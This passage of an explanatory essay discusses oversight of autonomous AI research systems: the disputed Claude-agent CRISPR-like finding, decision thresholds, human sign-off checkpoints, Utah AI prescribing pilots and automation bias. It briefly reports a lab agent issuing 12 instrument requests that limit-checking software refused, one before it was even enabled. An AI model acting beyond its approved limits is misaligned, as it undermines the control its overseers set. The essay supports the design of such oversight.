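In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found an enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool. According to MIT Technology Review's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ*, the agents had found a repeating pattern of DNA around a known enzyme, not a new enzyme. The announcement started a dispute that mixes three questions.

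Anyone with the same databases can check whether the pattern of genes and repeats exists. But nobody had established what it does by early October, according to Hunt (2026) in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. One biologist wrote in a widely shared post that finding odd clusters of genes and repeats is often the easy part. To show that the system works like CRISPR, researchers would have to find out in the laboratory what the enzyme does and whether it needs the repeats.

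**Is it new?** Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told Hunt that the pattern was "essentially the same finding" as his team's unpublished work. If so, another team had already found the pattern, but no literature search could have revealed that because the work was unpublished. Many systems may not search at all. Ding and colleagues found that only 38% of 24 research systems reported any method for checking novelty.

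The Irish Times reported in *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) that the Copenhagen team had been sharing its research with Claude. Mestre did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, but thought it more likely that people had guided the agents more than the company suggested. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team can't access them.

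Anthropic's reply and the Copenhagen team's claim to have found the pattern earlier could both be correct, because two groups searching similar data can find the same thing independently. The match alone can't show whether they did. Better evidence would be the instructions people gave the agents, the full log of the search, and dated records from Copenhagen.

If the two groups worked independently, the earlier Copenhagen result undermines Anthropic's claim to novelty but helps confirm that the pattern is real. If the agents were exposed to the Copenhagen work, the match confirms very little.

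### AI reviewers and human time

Developers may want another AI system to check findings because expert checking is slow, but the evidence so far is discouraging. The AI Scientist's automated reviewer was too lenient, and the AI auditor in Luo and colleagues' study missed some faults and raised many false alarms, even with full logs. Newer models would probably do better, but Mitchener and colleagues found no automated method that could reliably judge whether a claim is accurate, new and important.

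Adding more AI reviewers helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose each reviewer misses 22% of faulty projects. Three reviewers with independent mistakes would all miss the same faulty project only about 1% of the time, but three copies of one model that overlook the same faults would still miss 22%.

AI reviewers may be more useful if they redo the work without seeing the original answer. A reviewer could get the data and the question, write its own analysis, and then compare its result with the original. Any disagreement would go to a person.

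Human time for checking is likely to be scarce, judging by the figures for Kosmos. A run of up to 12 hours produces three or four discoveries, which together contain 75 to 100 claims. If an expert needs half an hour per claim, checking one run takes 38 to 50 hours, or about a working week. A single copy of Kosmos running continuously would keep about 15 experts busy. Redoing all the work in a run would take much longer, since the team estimates that it equals about four months of a scientist's reading and analysis.

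The A-Lab shows a similar imbalance. Its 17 days of experiments led to a dispute that took about two years to produce a correction. Sisson reports that the lab now works roughly 100 times as fast as a human researcher.

Experts can save time by checking a random sample of claims, but a small sample can miss a high error rate. If they check ten claims and find no errors, up to 26% of all the claims could still be wrong, at 95% confidence. With 50 claims and no errors, that limit falls to about 6%. Sampling also doesn't identify which of the unchecked claims are wrong, so experts should separately check any claim that many others depend on.

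## Deciding when a system may act and where people must approve

The decision to act on a hypothesis depends on how probable the evidence makes it and how bad a mistake would be. Suppose an AI system has run every check described so far and puts the probability of a hypothesis at 64%. That is more than enough to justify another cheap experiment, but far too little to justify giving patients a drug.

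### The threshold for acting

A system can act on a false hypothesis, at a loss of A, or hold back when the hypothesis is true, at a loss of B. If the hypothesis has probability p, the expected loss is (1 − p) × A from acting and p × B from holding back. Acting is better if (1 − p) × A is less than p × B, which rearranges to

p > A / (A + B)

If running a cheap follow-up assay (a laboratory test) on a false hypothesis wastes 1 unit of money, and dropping a true hypothesis loses 9 units of future benefit, the assay is worth running when the probability that the hypothesis is true exceeds 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. The threshold is higher for a treatment with serious side effects. If giving it when it doesn't work does 19 units of harm, and withholding it when it works loses 1 unit of benefit because patients already have a decent alternative, the probability that it works should exceed 19/(19 + 1),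 or 95%.

In the previous section's example (80% power, 5% false positives), the hypothesis has a 64% probability of being true after one positive result, which exceeds the threshold for the assay but not for the treatment. A second positive result raises the probability to 97%, which exceeds both thresholds.

The rule works only if the probability is right, and Adam's BCY1 result shows that a tiny p-value doesn't guarantee this. If only half of the findings a system rates at 97% turn out to be true, the system should use 50% for them in the formula. Operators can measure how often its findings are true by planting hypotheses with known answers.

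### Reversible actions and one more test

Being able to undo an action lowers its threshold. If doctors can stop the treatment at the first sign of harm and patients then recover fully, the loss from acting wrongly might fall from 19 to 1, and the threshold would fall from 95% to 50%. Nobody can recall an engineered microbe once it is in a river, so releasing one needs a much higher threshold. Waiting can also do permanent harm, for example when a patient's disease is getting worse.

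A system can often run another test before deciding. The comparison of options below uses the original losses for the treatment and a probability of 64%.

| Choice | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Treat now | 0.36 × 19 = 6.84 |
| Don't treat | 0.64 × 1 = 0.64 |
| Test once more and treat only if the result is positive | 0.47 |

The last figure combines a 1.8% chance of a loss of 19, if the treatment doesn't work but passes the test, and a 12.8% chance of a loss of 1, if it works but fails. The test reduces the expected loss by 0.17, so it is worth running if its expense and any harm from the delay total less than that.

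The same extra test would be worthless for the assay, because the system would run the assay whatever the test showed. A negative result would lower the probability from 64% to 27%, which is still above the 10% threshold.

### Who chooses the losses?

Philosophers have long argued about whether weighing these losses is part of science. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), Richard Rudner pointed out that evidence never fully proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough, and that this depends on how bad a mistake would be. He wanted much stronger evidence that a drug has no lethal amount of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of such mistakes inductive risk.

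Richard Jeffrey argued in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists can report the probability of a hypothesis instead of accepting or rejecting it. Other people can then weigh that probability against what they would lose by being wrong. The same batch of vaccine might be safe enough for animals but not for children, so no single standard of acceptance would suit both uses.

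Heather Douglas's *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) shows why reporting a probability doesn't fully solve the problem. Three groups of pathologists examined the same rat liver slides from a study of the pollutant dioxin and counted different numbers of tumours. Calling borderline slides cancerous produces more false alarms about dioxin, and calling them harmless hides more real danger. The pathologists had to choose between these risks before anyone could calculate a probability.

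If Rudner is right, every machine that acts on its own results contains a judgement about how bad each kind of error would be, even if nobody wrote it down. A system that accepts any finding with a p-value below 0.05 applies the same standard of evidence to claims about poisons as to claims about belt buckles. People should openly set the loss assigned to each error, and the system should have no way to change it.

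Jeffrey's approach suits a system like Co-Scientist, which only gives a scientist a ranked list. A closed loop also has to choose the next experiment, but it can store probabilities instead of marking findings true or false, and compare them with a different threshold for each kind of action. A finding with a 64% probability could then trigger a cheap assay without entering the database as a fact that rules out other experiments, the way the A-Lab's recorded reactions did.

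Douglas's argument implies that people need to approve earlier choices as well as the final action. Even a rule for discarding unusual wells trades one kind of error for another, so a person should approve it before the data arrive.

### Five possible sign-offs

| Sign-off | What the person decides | What the person needs to see |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Is this worth asking, and could the answer cause harm? | Earlier work, likely uses and misuses |
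| Protocol and safety | May the machines do this with these materials? | Every material, quantity and machine instruction |
| Analysis plan | Could this analysis count against the hypothesis? | Outcomes, exclusions and thresholds, before any results |
| Claim | Does the evidence support this wording? | Code, logs and failed tests as well as the report |
| Action | Are the losses and the threshold right? | The probability, who would bear the losses, and how to undo the action |

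Existing systems use different subsets of these checkpoints. Luo and colleagues describe two systems that write machine-learning papers, Carl and Zochi, in which people must verify the output after the ideas, the experiments and the write-up before the system continues. These checks cover the question and the claim, but the analysis plan has no separate checkpoint. People may also sign off for reasons that have little to do with whether a result is true. According to AI News (2025), Carl's reviewers give "continue" or "stop" signals mainly to save computing resources. A later version of Zochi ran without people until its manuscripts needed finishing touches.

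BLAZE, the system in *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026), has five checkpoints: topic, idea, experiment, submission, and ethics and authorship. BLAZE records each decision with its owner, time, reasons and scope, plus a digital fingerprint of the files the person approved. If the system changes a file afterwards, an auditor can tell that the approval no longer covers it.

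*Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (2026) describes a platform for analysing brain scans that, unlike Carl and Zochi, has a researcher approve, modify or reject the analysis plan before any of it runs. Software first checks the plan against a list of requirements. Missing a hard requirement, such as a proper scheme for dividing the data between training and testing, blocks the plan, while missing a soft one only produces a warning. For example, if experts disagree about a step in cleaning the scans, the system must either run the analysis both with and without that step or add a caveat. In a more autonomous mode, an AI critic or a fixed policy takes over the researcher's role.

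Some actions also need approval from people outside the project. Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* reports that the team obtained approval from an ethics board at the University of British Columbia for The AI Scientist's workshop papers. The reviewers were in effect subjects of the experiment, which took up their time.

Asking a person about every step would remove most of the benefit of automation. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes three common arrangements: approval before an action, review afterwards, and escalation, in which the agent works alone until a warning sign appears. Prior approval suits irreversible actions, and later review suits cheap, reversible ones. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) suggests escalation triggers such as low confidence, unusual outputs and reaching a set number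 of experiments. Low confidence is the least reliable of these, since it would not have flagged the BCY1 result.

### Approving limits instead of steps

A laboratory in Toronto has tried a compromise in which a person approves the limits of a whole series of experiments and the agent works freely within them. In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026) used this approach to compare ways of making an organic dye. The agent chose which of 28 small wells to measure next, ran the measuring instrument and interpreted the results, but robots didn't prepare the reactions.

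Before the agent could start, a researcher had to approve the goal, the measure of success, the instrument method, the amount injected, the number of injections and the permitted wells. A separate switch allowed the agent to run, and an emergency stop overrode everything. The agent could control the instrument only through software that checked each request against the limits. The software refused 12 requests in the first 52 minutes, including one the agent made before the researcher had switched the agent on.

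The agent later worked for 8 hours and 27 minutes without a message from the researcher, submitting 13 wells and analysing 16 results. It correctly flagged two wells where the sample transfer had probably failed. Three chemists independently reviewed its identification of the dye, and the team confirmed it by making a reference sample.

About 20 minutes after approving the limits, the researcher asked for every well to be measured and raised the maximum number of injections from 20 to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved plan, so the new number went into the database without approval. The agent used exactly 20 injections, so the higher limit did no harm, but the same route could have allowed a larger injection or a different method. An approval process has to cover amendments too, and only a person's account should have permission to make them.

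### Oversight that loosens with a record

Another approach is to start with strict oversight and relax it as the system builds a good record. One example is a prescribing pilot that began in Utah in October 2026. Each time the AI prescribes, it acts on the hypothesis that a treatment will help a particular patient, although it doesn't do research.

Nolla Health lets adults get prescriptions for creams and other topical acne treatments through an app, without seeing a doctor. The AI can choose only from preapproved treatments, and it doesn't handle severe acne or prescribe pills, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). Physician review loosens in three stages.

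| Stage | Patients | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100 | Every prescription, before the patient receives it |
| 2 | Up to 500 | Every case, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | A sample, afterwards |

ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), which draws on a company blog post, adds that two physicians independently review each case in the first stage. In the third stage, a physician reviews 10% of prescriptions each month, and every case that involves a side effect or that the system escalates. ASCO AI in Oncology reports weekly samples instead. To move to the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

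A system with no errors on record may still have a true error rate above zero. If the true error rate is r and the cases are independent, the chance of no errors in n cases is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for r gives the 95% upper confidence bound on the error rate, which is about 3% after 100 cases without an error and about 0.6% after 500. This bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases.

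Rare harms can therefore go undetected. If the AI causes a serious adverse event in one patient in 1,000, there is a 90% chance of seeing none in the first 100 patients and a 61% chance of seeing none in 500. An AI can reach the 95% agreement target by chance. If physicians would agree with it only 90% of the time in the long run, it still has about a 6% chance of reaching the target in the first 100 cases. Physicians can also agree with a prescription that is wrong.

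Checking only a sample of prescriptions can easily miss individual errors. If 1,000 prescriptions in a month include five bad ones, a random 10% sample has only about a 41% chance of containing any of them. Reviewing every reported side effect helps, but only with errors whose effects patients notice and report.

The calculation also assumes that conditions stay the same. If the company updates its model or starts treating different kinds of patients, the old record provides little evidence about the new situation, so the count should go back to zero.

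Other Utah pilots have stricter stages. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah's First-in-the-Nation Regulatory Innovation*, a physician must check the first 250 prescription renewals by the company Legion in advance, with more than 98% agreement, and the next 1,000 afterwards, with more than 99%. Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions for 192 drugs, has stages of the same size. The health-law scholar Michelle Mello considers these meaningful safeguards, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*.

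Critics oppose any loosening of human review. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) warned that in staged designs this review becomes "episodic rather than continuous". In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a physician was still approving every renewal before it went to a pharmacy. This reply addresses concerns about the first stage but not the later ones, which were the point of the pilot.

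### How well people catch machine errors

Staged oversight, like every sign-off, relies on people noticing mistakes. Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much, can lead them to follow bad advice or overlook problems the machine didn't flag.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) measured automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was right, the radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct only 20% of the time and the most experienced 46%.

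A clean record is weaker evidence when reviewers miss errors. If they notice only half of them, finding none in 500 cases is compatible with a true error rate of up to 1.2%, compared with 0.6% if they noticed every error.

Human checks can still be worthwhile. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (Zhu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) compared two versions of a system that writes social science papers, running each 100 times. In the first, a language model did everything. In the second, people had to approve the research question, the strategy for identifying cause and effect, and publication. The second version also used fixed programs, instead of the model's own code, to prepare and analyse data.

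| | Without sign-offs | With sign-offs and fixed programs |
|---|---|---|
| The data could not answer the question | 63% | 17% |
| The strategy was not credible | 69% | 35% |
| The text did not match the results | 71% | 22% |
| Any critical failure | 72% | 16% |

The improvement is large, but the fall from 72% to 16% probably overstates it. In the second column, the share of runs with any critical failure is lower than the share with each individual problem, so some of these problems can't have counted as critical failures. This may be because people stopped some bad runs at a sign-off and stopped runs didn't count as failures. The strategy row is a safer guide, and it shows that even with human approval, about a third of the runs lacked a credible way to tell cause from effect.

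The improvement also can't be attributed to the sign-offs alone, because the fixed programs changed at the same time. Another 80 runs suggested that each part helps on its own. The study did not measure how long people spent on each decision or how often they disagreed.

Ding and colleagues argue that human oversight is itself a check, so somebody must establish how reliable it is. Many developers say there is a "human in the loop" without specifying what that person verifies, what information they see or how often they are right. A careless sign-off can be worse than none, because it makes an unchecked result look verified.

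Operators can test human reviewers much as they test the system, by mixing plans with known flaws in with the real ones and counting how many the reviewers reject. If a reviewer catches eight of 20, that reviewer's sign-off should count as a weak check. Reviewers will probably do better if they write down their own judgement before seeing the system's. As with AI reviewers, a second person helps most if the two make different mistakes, so neither should see the other's answer before giving their own.

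### What the law requires

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies similar reasoning about losses in its January 2025 draft guidance on using AI to produce evidence about the safety, effectiveness or quality of drugs. A company first defines the question and the exact role of the AI model. It then assesses the model's risk, which depends on how much the decision relies on the model and how serious a wrong decision would be. In one of the FDA's examples, a model is used to decide which trial participants can go home after taking a drug that sometimes causes a life-threatening reaction. The decision rests on the model alone and a mistake could kill someone, so the company needs very strong evidence that the model is reliable.

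The FDA's draft guidance doesn't cover drug discovery, so a system like Robin could propose a drug such as ripasudil without following it. FDA guidance isn't legally binding even when final, though a company that ignores it may struggle to get a drug approved.

Article 14 of the European Union's binding AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems, a category that includes many medical devices. The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it, and they must stay aware of automation bias. However, the Act exempts AI systems built and used solely for scientific research, so a robot testing yeast genes would normally fall outside it. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for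 AI in products such as medical devices. Developers therefore need to check which date applies to them.

Utah's agreement with Nolla Health relaxes certain state rules for 12 months but is explicitly not an endorsement. Federal law still applies, and the law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that this leaves open whether the app is a medical device that needs FDA review and whether an AI system may prescribe at all.

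Two terms in the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) would also suit research systems. The first prevents the company from using its terms of service to escape liability for harm that the AI causes. The company therefore bears some of the loss from acting wrongly, which gives it a reason not to set its threshold too low. The second requires any change to the approved plan to be in writing and signed by every party, the safeguard that the Toronto laboratory lacked.

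### Should people leave the loop?

The first argument for less supervision is speed. The Toronto agent worked for more than eight hours without anyone sending it instructions, and made 13 submissions in that time. If each had needed a person's approval, most would have had to wait. Delays also do more harm when the hypothesis concerns a treatment that people need.

People also make mistakes that machines can avoid. They mislabel samples, get tired and try analyses until one gives the answer they want. Zhu and colleagues kept people out of the statistical calculations for this reason, just as they kept the language model out. Their theoretical model also implies that a sign-off isn't always worth a researcher's time. If a step produces few candidates and a specific check adds little, the researcher does better to oversee the whole project.

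In Wik's article, Adam's builder King and a colleague expect autonomous systems to take over the routine cycles of forming and testing hypotheses, while people set priorities, interpret the wider significance of results and ensure ethical oversight.

David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute in London is more sceptical. In Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research*, he says that science is a shared human practice of interpretation and negotiation, and that a predictive model captures only a small part of it. The data also reflect whose questions scientists chose to study in the past. A system that learns from these data may keep neglecting people whose questions were overlooked, and checking its p-values would not reveal that.

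Messeri and Crockett (2024) argue in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* that researchers who rely on AI may believe they understand more than they do, or that they are exploring every hypothesis when they are exploring only those that suit the tools. Scientists could then produce more results while understanding less. If this happens, human approval will also become a weaker check, because fewer people will have the practical knowledge to spot a bad experiment.

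King and Leslie agree that people should choose the questions and interpret the answers. They disagree about whether routine work can be separated from interpretation, and the evidence favours caution. At the A-Lab, the seemingly routine task of reading an X-ray pattern involved judging what counts as a new material. But Adam didn't need a person to approve each plate of yeast, and a biologist could have caught the BCY1 error by reviewing the conclusion alone.

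This suggests that people should focus on the analysis plan, the claim, and any action that is dangerous or hard to undo, and let machines run cheap, reversible steps within approved limits. A laboratory could test this policy by randomly assigning projects to either step-by-step approval or approved limits, planting the same errors in both groups, and counting how many of the errors reach the final reports.
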